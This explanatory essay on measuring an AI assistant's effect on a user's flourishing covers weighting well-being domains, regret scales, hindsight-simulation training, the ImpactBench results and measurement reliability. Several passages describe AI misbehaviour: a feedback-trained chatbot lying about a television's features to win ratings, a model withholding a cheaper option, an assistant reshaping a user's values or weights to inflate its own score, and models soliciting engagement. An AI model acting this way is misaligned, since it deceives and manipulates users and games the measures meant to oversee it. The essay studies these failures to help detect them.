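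Leaving out a domain gives it a weight of zero, so a developer should include the parts of life that the assistant could plausibly damage as well as those it is supposed to improve. For the evening user, that means including relationships and autonomy, even if the developer expects the main benefit to be a better mood. The developer could add Ryff's autonomy questions to VanderWeele's 12 and score them separately, because the two questionnaires use different answer scales.

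### How much each part should count

Suppose the evening user answers VanderWeele's questions before she starts using the assistant and again three months later.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7 | 9 |
| Health | 6 | 6 |
| Meaning | 7 | 7 |
| Character | 7 | 7 |
| Relationships | 6 | 4 |
| Finances | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If a user's happiness score rises by two points and her relationships score falls by two, the average stays the same. A developer who looks only at this combined score, or composite, will conclude that nothing happened. The separate scores, known as a profile, suggest that the assistant may be cheering her up while she withdraws from other people. She may instead have left an unhappy relationship and lost some of the couple's friends, but the developer now knows to ask about her relationships.

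Averaging the scores assumes that a point of happiness is worth as much as a point of relationships. It can also count the same thing twice. Happiness and health correlated at 0.73 in the German sample, and a good mood may raise a user's ratings of both.

One alternative is to estimate the weights from the trade-offs people say they would make. If people value a one-point gain on one aspect of well-being as much as a two-point gain on another, the first should have twice the weight. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot used this method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that improved or worsened different aspects from a long list. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom received high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

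These weights have a clearer justification than equal ones, but they rest on hypothetical choices, and people often predict their own feelings badly. They are also averages, and the evening user may care more about her friends, or less about security, than the typical respondent. A developer could instead ask her to make a series of such choices. If she would accept a one-point loss in relationships only for a gain of at least two points in happiness, relationships should count twice as much as happiness.

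Let w_H and w_R be the weights on happiness and relationships, with all six weights adding up to 1. The change in her composite is then

ΔW = 2w_H − 2w_R

so it depends entirely on which of the two domains has the greater weight.

| How the scores are combined | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Relationships count double | 6.57 | 6.29 | −0.29 |
| Happiness counts double | 6.71 | 7.00 | +0.29 |
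| Geometric mean | 6.65 | 6.48 | −0.17 |

The geometric mean multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. It falls only slightly here, and it doesn't show which part of her life got worse.

Letting the user set the weights is simpler than estimating them, and it respects her view of what matters. But she may give relationships an unusually high weight after a quarrel, or a low one when she has given up on them. If she changes the weights between two questionnaires, her composite can change even if her answers don't. The developer should recalculate her earlier scores with the new weights and show her both results. The assistant also shouldn't help her choose the weights if it benefits from a higher composite, since it could raise the composite in the example above by persuading her that friends matter less.

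A developer assessing one user rarely needs a composite score. Six scores are few enough to read separately, and the user can say what she thinks of a gain in one that comes with a loss in another. A developer who needs a single number, for instance to compare two versions of an assistant, should report the six scores beside it.

### Standard questions or fitted ones

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that one list can serve everybody. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what counts as doing well depends on the person, their situation, and why someone is asking. She therefore wants theories of well-being for particular groups, such as children or carers of the chronically ill, and measures based on those theories. A questionnaire for carers might ask whether they are exhausted and get time to themselves, which a general scale would miss.

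On this view, the developer should ask the evening user about her specific situation, such as whether she can say what she thinks at home without fear of a quarrel, and whether she makes decisions about the relationship without first checking them with the assistant. Her answers could change within weeks, and the developer would learn far more from them than from a one-point change in "meaning and purpose".

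The usual argument for standard scales is that they allow comparison. A developer can compare a user's scores with those of other users or published studies, and other researchers can check the results. Standard wording also makes it harder for the developer to pick questions that flatter the product. Comparison with other people matters less when the aim is to help one user, but her scores still need to be comparable over time. Questions tailored to her life can make this difficult. For example, questions about quarrels with her partner no longer apply if she leaves the relationship, so her record on them ends just when the developer most wants to know how she is doing.

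A developer can use both standard and fitted questions. *Longitudinal associations between domains of flourishing* used a 40-question version of VanderWeele's measure that researchers had adapted for one employer. This version kept some of the original questions, including those on life satisfaction and satisfying relationships, so their results remain comparable. The evening user could answer the 12 standard questions every month or two and a few fitted ones more often. The fitted questions would need checking, because nobody else has tested them.

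### Proposals to judge AI by flourishing

In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed flourishing as a standard for AI. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) want developers to consider how each product affects its users in all six of VanderWeele's domains, in the short and long term. They suggest that the 12 questions could help in randomised trials, and they want assistants to send people back to friends, family and counsellors more often. They accept that measures of flourishing "will always be imperfect" but think using them is better than the present lack of safeguards. VanderWeele declares consulting fees from the technology company Gloo, which also has a licence agreement with Harvard.

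Their most controversial recommendation is that companies stop making most or all chatbots designed for companionship. They argue that such products may relieve loneliness for a while but leave people with less time, motivation and ability for face-to-face relationships. They also call for studies of the long-term effects, so they are making the recommendation before they have the evidence they want. The recommendation rests partly on their view that human relationships are part of flourishing and that a machine can't supply them. A user who is content with a companion chatbot might reject that view, and her questionnaire answers alone could not settle the disagreement.

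*Optimising for Flourishing*, which Teubner co-wrote, goes further and proposes adding flourishing to the objective that an AI system maximises:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are their weights. The paper predicts that flourishing will become the dominant term as material abundance grows. But it says that its framework is not a ready-made reward function, that nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in the field, and that flourishing should not become a single score to maximise regardless of the consequences.

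To prevent that, the paper sets several conditions for expanding the use of an AI system. The overall effect must be positive compared with what would otherwise have happened, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, and the system must do at least as well as feasible alternatives. The evening user's assistant would fail the condition on weights, because its effect changes from −0.29 to +0.29 depending on which domain counts double. If she and the developer had agreed that relationships must stay at 5 or above, it would also fail the threshold condition.

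Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, worry more about who decides what flourishing means. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it contains hidden values, pushes users towards a narrow set of goals and presents this as kindness. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals for her. They would also let users choose an assistant that simply follows instructions.

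For a questionnaire, this means the evening user should know which domains the developer tracks, help choose them, and be able to refuse. She may still drop the relationship questions just as she begins to withdraw from other people, so the developer could ask her in advance whether she would want to be told if that happened. If she said yes, a warning would follow her own wishes, and she could still decide that the change was worth it.

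### Benchmarks that score the model

Some tests with "flourishing" in their titles or aims score AI models' answers rather than people's lives. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced one such benchmark, which covers seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning and faith. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension can't easily hide a low score on another. A high overall score means that the model gave answers rated as supportive, whether or not anyone acted on them.

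*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave over whole conversations. It turns concerns from experts and existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing one good or bad behaviour. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. Another model plays the user for six turns and puts pressure on the model under test. A third model then reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred. With six scenarios per metric and ten models under test, this comes to 48,540 conversations.

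The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* gives examples close to the evening user's case. In emotional conversations, models often encouraged healthy coping but avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

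The automated judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts often disagreed with each other on some metrics. The conversations are stress tests, so the percentages don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab states that the scores don't directly measure effects on users, and that passing a test of support for a user's agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

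A survey can also ask people directly how AI has affected their lives. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% of 1,025 Americans reported a positive overall influence and about 4% a negative one. These answers are about real lives, but respondents have to guess how their lives would have gone without AI.

A developer can run ImpactBench before release to find behaviour that looks risky, which takes far less time than following users for months. But it can't detect the drop in the evening user's relationships score from 6 to 4. An assistant might pass every test of respect for her autonomy and still take up the two hours a night she used to spend with friends, while another might fail for calling her "dear" without doing her any harm. Researchers would have to compare benchmark scores with the later profiles of people who used the same models to find out which scores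 matter. MIT Media Lab describes linking the benchmark's scores to real outcomes as an essential next step.

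## Using regret and later endorsement as a signal

If the evening user's relationships score falls because she has left her partner, a flourishing scale won't show whether she thinks leaving was a mistake, so the developer has to ask her. Her answer will concern one choice and come after she has lived with some of the consequences, so it is easier to connect to the assistant's advice than a change in her life satisfaction would be. But people also change their minds about past choices for reasons unrelated to whether the choice was good for them, and the assistant's influence may be one of those reasons.

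### Three judgements about the past

People feel regret when they think another choice would have been better, and disappointment when things turn out worse than they hoped, even if no other choice would have helped. Suppose the evening user plans a careful talk with her partner and he walks out halfway through. She may be disappointed and still think she was right to try. A developer who asks only "Are you happy with how it went?" will record her disappointment and may blame good advice for it.

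She can also judge how the assistant influenced her. She might be glad she left her partner but resent an assistant that kept describing him in the worst possible light. Or she might wish she had stayed, yet think the assistant helped her consider the decision fairly.

| Judgement | What she compares | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over a choice | What she chose and what she could have chosen | Do you wish you had chosen otherwise? |
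| Disappointment with an outcome | What happened and what she expected | Did it turn out worse than you expected? |
| Endorsement of having been influenced | How the assistant affected her and how she would want it to | Knowing how the assistant influenced you, are you glad it did? |

### The Decision Regret Scale

Most research on regret over medical decisions uses a five-item questionnaire that Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* describes the questionnaire as a measure of "distress or remorse after a [healthcare] decision". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) describes the scoring. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply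 by 25, reverse the scores for the two negative statements, and average the five results. The final score runs from 0 (no regret) to 100.

The evening user might answer as follows six months after leaving her partner.

| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 4 (disagree) | 25 after reversal |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 3 (neither) | 50 |
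| The choice did me a lot of harm | 3 (neither) | 50 |
| The decision was a wise one | 2 (agree) | 25 |

Her score is 175/5 = 35. The scoring note in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research measures, omits the reversal and the division by five. Following it literally would give a person with no regret a score of 200.

Researchers have not agreed on a cutoff. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a score above 25 is commonly treated as important regret, while Becerra-Perez and colleagues call 30 or more "moderate to strong". By either standard the evening user has considerable regret, although she agrees that leaving was right and wise and denies regretting it. Someone who avoids the ends of every scale would score 25 without having any regret. A developer following one person should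 therefore read the five answers as well as the total. The statement about harm needs particular care, because a break-up can hurt badly and still be the right choice.

Most people report little regret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues telephoned 258 Canadian patients two weeks after a visit to a family doctor. Their mean regret score was 11.7, and 43% scored 0. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 61% of 136 patients scored 0. Because no one can score below 0, the scale can reveal bad advice but can't distinguish adequate advice from excellent advice.

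Regret also depends on how hard the decision was. Of the 50 Canadian patients who had felt seriously torn right after the visit, 11 later reported moderate to strong regret, compared with 17 of the other 201. People who consult an assistant about their hardest decisions will therefore report more regret than people who use one to choose a restaurant, even if the first assistant gives better advice. A fair comparison needs users who faced similar decisions and felt similarly unsure.

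The scale has other limits for tracking one user. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that the original validation did not test whether people give the same answers when asked again. Regret also correlated only weakly with overall quality of life in that validation (between −0.30 and −0.25). A weak correlation is expected for a measure of a single decision, but it means that low regret is weak evidence of how the rest of a user's life is going.

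Developers also can't assume that the scale will work for advice from an AI. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* reports that answers to the five items agree well, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.81 and 0.92. In the sample of lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha was only 0.401. Rewording the items carries a similar risk. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found two studies that adapted the scale for patients' relatives without validating the new version.

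PhenX Toolkit adds that the scale suits a discrete decision but fits an ongoing process poorly. The developer can ask the evening user about her decision to leave her partner or to send him a particular message. A question about "your decision to use the assistant for three months" would cover many decisions, and she may regret only some of them.

### Returns and reversals

People also show regret by undoing things. They return purchases, cancel subscriptions, withdraw job applications and move back in with former partners. An assistant's user might delete something she told it. These actions take some effort, so she is less likely to do them just to be polite, and the developer doesn't have to interrupt her with a question.

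How often users reverse their choices is an imperfect measure of regret, because some choices can't be undone and others are hard to undo. A shop that charges for returns will record fewer of them without selling better products. A reversal can also be a mistake. If a user goes back to a partner who frightens her, the developer shouldn't conclude that leaving was wrong. Penalizing an assistant for every reversal could also teach it to talk users out of changing their minds.

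### Training on feedback given afterwards

Developers commonly train assistants on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation. At that point, they have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

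The method rests on a distinction between two ways of estimating the value of a conversation. In simplified form:

Foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

Hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having the resolution a customer needs. U(s) is how well things will go for her in that state, given what she does after the conversation. The two formulas differ only in the probabilities. b(s) is how likely she thinks s is after the conversation, while p(s) comes from a separate model of the world that can predict s without using the conversation.

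Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score buying the cheapest suitable set as 1, buying nothing as 0, and buying an unsuitable set as −1. If the chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, the customer may be 90% sure of it and buy the set. The foresight value, which is what she expects the purchase to be worth, is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and the value is 0, so feedback based on foresight rewards the lie. Once she learns that the set lacks 8K, the value of the lie falls to −1, below the 0 for telling the truth.

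The assistant can raise b(s) by sounding confident, but it can't raise p(s), because its words aren't an input to the world model. It can still influence what the customer does, and it gets more reward when that leads her to a better outcome. Raising false hopes no longer increases its reward by itself. This remains true if the world model is sometimes wrong, since the assistant's words can't make the model's errors larger.

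Errors in the world model can still produce bad advice. If the model wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, persuading the customer to buy it would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, more than telling her the truth. The evaluator sees the outcome but also remembers the conversation, so a chatbot could still gain something by being charming.

Liang and colleagues carried out the training with simulated customers, in these steps.

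1. A language model plays a customer with a fixed requirement. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the customer picks one of the products or buys nothing.
3. The simulation reveals an outcome. With "partial hindsight", a buyer learns whether her own purchase meets the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", she learns everything about all three products.
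4. The customer compares two such visits and says which shop served her better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred visits.

In one set of runs, a small model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' actual utility was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. The drop in satisfaction was clearly worth accepting here, since the higher ratings came from customers who didn't yet know what they had bought.

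Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each period's consequences count γ times as much as those of the period before, the evaluator's comparison after N periods can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (largest possible difference between the two options)

Suppose each week after the evening user's break-up counts 2% less than the week before, so γ is 0.98. After four weeks, the bound is still 90% of the largest possible difference (0.98⁵ = 0.90). After a year, it is 34%. Asking her after a month may therefore be little better than asking on the day. The proof also assumes her preferences stay the same, which is reasonable for someone buying a television but doubtful for someone ending a long relationship.

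### What happened with real people

The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios, with 10 people per model in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, with the returns used to calculate the regret rate.

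| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings were almost identical before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either model. After the outcome, they differed by more than a point. The early ratings correlated with actual utility for customers of the hindsight-trained model, but had no detectable relationship with utility for customers of the other model.

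This is good evidence that missing information can make immediate ratings misleading. But the typical participant finished the study in under five minutes. The researchers had assigned the requirement, the purchase was imaginary, and one fact determined whether it was a mistake. Participants had no chance to get used to the television or be changed by owning it. The study therefore tests the effect of learning a hidden fact and doesn't cover how people adapt to a choice over several years.

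The outcome of a break-up would also be much harder to simulate. A world model can look up a television's resolution, but it would have to predict whether the evening user will be lonely next spring and what she will think about that. The developer would need to compare her simulated regret with the regret of real users. Liang and colleagues found that their simulated customers' preferences matched those of the majority of people in all 10 scenarios, but those scenarios were about shopping too. They acknowledge that decisions with many stages may need a more adaptive form of simulation.

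### Regret at confiding in an assistant

A trial by Google DeepMind came closer to the evening user's situation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model with memory of earlier sessions, one with a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

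After the last session, participants rated three statements adapted to disclosure: that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Neither personalised version produced significantly more regret than the ordinary one. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations for the questionnaire version and 0.08 for the memory version. According to a figure caption, the questionnaire version "may increase" regret, but the result is too uncertain to support this. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.04 points less regret than the control group to 0.32 points more. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small one.

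The questions covered sharing information, not following advice, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone regretted what they later said to a partner or friend. Little could have happened to make participants regret sharing, either, because the researchers kept the conversations confidential and participants answered on the fifth day. Someone who confides in a commercial assistant might not regret it until a data leak years later.

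People also can't regret disclosures they haven't noticed. The rate at which participants disclosed personal information grew faster over the five sessions for those who talked to the model with a memory, according to an automated count, but they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting users easily see and remove what they have shared. This would also improve the measure, because the evening user could review what she had shared before saying whether she was glad she had shared it.

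### Why people misjudge their own choices

Even someone who knows what happened may credit or blame a decision for luck. In experiments by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people rated a decision to operate as worse when the patient died than when he recovered, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. If advice has an 80% chance of working, it will fail for about one user in five. Averaging over thousands of users removes much of this error, but the evening user leaves her partner only once, so her luck can't be averaged out. The developer can ask her both "Was it a good decision given what you knew?" and "Are you glad about how it turned out?", though her answer to one will probably influence her answer to the other.

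People also come to accept choices they can't undo. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had photography students choose which of two of their own prints to keep. Some could swap prints over the next few days, and those who couldn't ended up liking their print more. The students didn't foresee this, and most people preferred having the option to swap. The greater liking among students who couldn't swap was presumably real, and a hedonist should count it as a benefit. But they would probably have come to like the other print just as well, so their liking isn't evidence that they chose the better one. The evening user may similarly feel surer about leaving once her partner has married someone else.

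Some people will defend a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained the choice as if they had made it, sometimes mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

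Ending a relationship is very different from choosing a face in a few seconds, and the evening user won't forget whether she left. But she could easily forget why. If she left mainly because she was tired of quarrelling, and the assistant later tells her it was because she wanted independence, she may accept its version and give good reasons for it. The developer should therefore let her write down her reasons when she decides, and later show her those words instead of the assistant's summary.

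Regret also changes with time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people to name their most regrettable action and their most regrettable failure to act. 53% regretted the action more when they considered the past week, but 84% regretted the failure to act more when they considered their whole lives. Kahneman suspected that many of these lifelong regrets were wistful and not very painful. In a joint 1998 paper, the three reported that regrets about inaction included both wistfulness and despair.

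Which advice looks good depends on when the developer asks users about regret. After a month, an assistant that encourages people to leave, move or speak up will look worse than one that advises them to wait, but the order may reverse after ten years. A developer who trains an assistant on early regret could make it too cautious without ever collecting the later answers that would show the mistake.

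Finally, people rarely find out what the alternative would have been like. Liang and colleagues report a failure of this kind even in the hindsight-trained shopping model. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot told her that only a $950 model qualified and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. After buying the $950 model, she would see that it had adjustable racks and have no reason to regret her choice, though she had overpaid by $180. Oracle hindsight would have shown her the cheaper one. The evening user can't have oracle hindsight about her relationship, because nobody can show her how the year would have gone if she had stayed.

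### Endorsement by a changed person

Even if a user has all the facts, remembers her reasons correctly and judges a decision fairly, her later endorsement may not show that the decision was good for her, because it may have changed what she values.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discussed this problem in a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. One of her cases is a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has the baby, she will love him and be glad that he exists, and her gladness will be entirely reasonable, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have a baby now. Her attachment to him will give her a reason to prefer the life that includes him. She doesn't have that reason when she decides, and if she waited she could become just as attached to a different child.

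The evening user could be in the same position. If she leaves, she may make new friends and be unable to wish for a life without them. If she stays, she may have a child with her partner and feel the same about the child. Either way, she will sincerely say she is glad, and the developer will record an endorsement of whatever the assistant advised.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that some choices have a value people can't assess beforehand. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted is delighted and recommends it, but they now have a vampire's preferences. A human can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, which would also change what she cares about. Paul thinks having a child can be like this. She suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become, since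 they can't predict how good that life would be for them.

Giving authority to the person as she was before the choice would count against many changes that almost everyone thinks are good. A heavy drinker may not want to become someone who enjoys sober evenings, and a teenager may see no point in the books she will later love. The later self often knows things that the earlier self didn't, so the developer has to distinguish learning from a mere change of preference. The two often happen together. If the evening user says she has discovered that she likes living alone, she may have learned something that was always true of her, or she may have changed so that it became true.

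An assistant makes later endorsement harder to interpret because it can change a user's values and then ask whether they approve of the result. Suppose it spends months encouraging the evening user to see needing other people as a weakness. Her friendships lapse, her relationships score falls from 6 to 4, and she says she is glad to be more self-sufficient. The assistant would then score well on endorsement because of values it had taught her.

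Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that such changes can begin quickly. After five days, participants' agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI had risen in all three groups, by 0.74 points on average. Participants then judged whether they had been right to share such information themselves. All three groups used the chatbot, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the shift. But if the conversations caused it, participants were judging their disclosures by a standard that disclosing had helped to change.

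### When later endorsement is evidence of benefit

Later endorsement is good evidence when the person would probably have reacted differently if the choice had been bad for her. The shopping study meets this condition, because buyers who learned they had the wrong television could return it and often did. A break-up meets it much less well, because many things push people towards being glad about whatever they chose.

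Suppose 95% of users who benefited from a major decision say they are glad they made it, but so do 80% of those it harmed. If the developer initially thinks benefit and harm are equally likely, learning that a user is glad raises the probability that she benefited from 50% to only 54% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.80)). Learning that she is not glad lowers it to 20% (0.05/(0.05 + 0.20)). When most people end up endorsing their choices, regret is stronger evidence of harm than endorsement is of benefit, although luck and hindsight can still make someone regret a good decision.

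Comparing groups helps because the pressure to be glad affects all of them. If the developer randomly gives some users a version of the assistant that challenges them more, and those users later report less regret over similar decisions, that version may well be giving better advice. The developer should also check whether the version changed what those users value, since it could also reduce regret by being better at persuading people to accept their choices.

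A user's later judgement is most informative about small choices that she makes repeatedly and can make differently next time. For example, she might decide ten times in three months whether to send her partner an angry message that night or wait. She will see the results of both, and neither is likely to change her values much. If she is usually glad the next day that she waited, the assistant has good reason to suggest waiting.

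Before a decision such as leaving, the developer can ask her what she hopes will change and what would make her consider it a mistake. If she wanted to sleep better and see her sister more, and a year later she does both, the goals she held before the decision support her endorsement. If she does neither but says they no longer matter to her, the developer should ask why. She may have learned that her sister was part of the problem, or she may be repeating something the assistant told her.

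She should also know how the assistant influenced her before she endorses the influence. The developer could show her that it raised the idea of leaving in 30 conversations and couples counselling in none. If she is still glad, her endorsement counts for more because she has had a real opportunity to object. But this check can fail too if months of conversation have changed what she finds objectionable. A friend who knew her before might notice the change, but could mistake a good change for a bad one.

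## Checking whether a measure can detect change in one person

The evening user's relationships score fell from 6 to 4 over three months. She may have lost touch with her friends, answered after a bad weekend, or come to expect more of a friendship. Before acting on the drop, the developer needs to know how much her score varies when nothing in her life has changed. Most published reliability figures don't measure this, because researchers calculated them to compare people with each other.

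### Three parts of a rating

Each rating combines the user's usual level, the real difference between that occasion and her usual level, and error. Let P be the variance of usual levels across users, D the variance of one user's real ups and downs, and E the variance of the error in a single answer. Suppose every user answers m questions on each of k occasions. If the developer averages all of a user's answers, the reliability of comparisons between users is roughly

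P / (P + D/k + E/(km))

The reliability of one user's movements from one occasion to the next is

D / (D + E/m)

The second formula comes from *A Procedure for Evaluating Sensitivity to Within-Person Change* (Cranford, Shrout and colleagues, 2006), which pointed out that diary researchers often borrowed their measures from studies of differences between people. The number of occasions, k, appears only in the first formula, so more days of data make the ranking of users more reliable but don't make any single day's score more precise. To make a day's score more precise, the developer has to ask more or better questions each time.

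A measure can be much more reliable for comparing people than for detecting change in one person. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024) sent 782 Spanish students four prompts a day for two weeks, asking them to rate five positive and four negative feelings from 1 to 7. Between-person reliability was 0.99 for both, but within-person reliability was 0.48 for positive feelings and 0.59 for negative feelings. So about half of the variation in a student's positive score from one prompt to the next was error.

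The study's variances explain most of the 0.99. For positive feeling, the variance was 0.94 between students and 0.81 within them, and the average student answered 43 prompts. That gives 0.94/(0.94 + 0.81/43), or 0.98. Almost any question would rank people well after 43 repetitions if their usual levels differ.

### Reliability of momentary ratings

Other studies report higher within-person figures. *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* averaged four feelings on each scale, and *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being* averaged nine. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* followed participants for six months.

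| Study and measure | Between people | Within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues, positive feeling | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues, negative feeling | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| *Social Mismatch*, positive feeling | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| *Social Mismatch*, negative feeling | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| *Emotional synchrony*, positive feeling | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| *Suicidal Ideation*, negative feeling | 0.74 | 0.83 |

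The last row reverses the usual order. Only 24% of the variance in negative feeling in that study was between people, so D was large compared with P. A scale that works well for people whose feelings swing widely may work badly for a calm user, whose D is small. The participants also answered only about 29% of their prompts, and a reliability figure covers only the answers people gave.

Some high consistency figures are misleading. *Capturing affective states in everyday life* warns that when people rate most negative feelings at or near zero, their answers agree almost automatically. A user who enters zero for "afraid", "hostile" and "ashamed" every day will look very consistent, but the scale may miss a mild worsening.

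Reliability also varies from person to person. Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha for each student's answers over time. The alphas ranged from below zero to 0.97 for positive feeling and from below zero to 0.99 for negative feeling. Most students' alphas were higher than the group figures suggest, with 87% above 0.60 for positive feeling and 67% for negative. The individual and group figures probably differ because the two calculations define error differently. If a student always rates "relaxed" a point below "happy", that gap adds to the error in the group calculation but doesn't affect her own alpha.

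A very low alpha can mean that a user answers carelessly or that she has had an uneventful fortnight. Alpha depends on her answers to different questions rising and falling together, so it can be low when she has few real ups and downs. Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues noted that the students with the lowest values had either missed many prompts or varied little in their answers. A developer who discarded every user with a low alpha would therefore exclude some of the most contented ones.

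Averaging several feelings can also hide change. *Improving the comparability of momentary affect assessments and accounting for item-specific effects* (Koch, Jähne and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 72% of studies that follow people's feelings over time use such averages. It gives the example of someone who is very stressed but not sad at one moment, then very sad but not stressed at the next. Her average negative feeling stays level although her state has changed. Something similar could happen to the evening user if her quarrels stopped but she became lonely.

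Which feelings a developer asks about also affects how quickly a change can appear. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, ratings of feeling cheerful, relaxed and stressed varied a lot from one prompt to the next, while ratings of feeling insecure, lonely and sad varied least. If an assistant crowds out a user's friendships, the harm may appear in the slower-changing ratings. A developer could miss it by keeping only the questions whose answers vary most because they seem more sensitive.

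### Asking the same question twice

Many apps ask only one question, so there are no other answers to compare the response with. In *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022) solved this by repeating one randomly chosen question within the same short survey. They treated any difference between the two answers as error, because a person's feelings hardly change in a few seconds. *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?*, a summary from m-Path, the survey platform whose team did the research, describes one test in which 91 people received ten prompts a day for a week. Repeated ratings differed by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

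Error made up about 27% of the variance, but the two accounts differ on which variance this was. m-Path describes it as variation within each person, which implies a within-person reliability of about 0.73. The paper's abstract describes it as "total variability", which may include differences between people. If it does, and those differences made up half of the total, as they roughly did among the Spanish students, error would account for 54% of the variation within a person and within-person reliability would be only 0.46.

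A developer can avoid the uncertainty by running the test on the individual user. Suppose the evening user answers one mood question twice in each survey for two weeks, and the squared differences between her paired answers average 128. Both answers contain error, so the error variance of a single answer is half of that, 64, and a typical error is 8 points. If her ratings have a standard deviation of 15 over the two weeks, their variance is 225. Error accounts for 64/225, or 28%, of that variance, so her within-person reliability is 0.72. This estimate is probably a little too high, because she may remember her first answer and repeat it.

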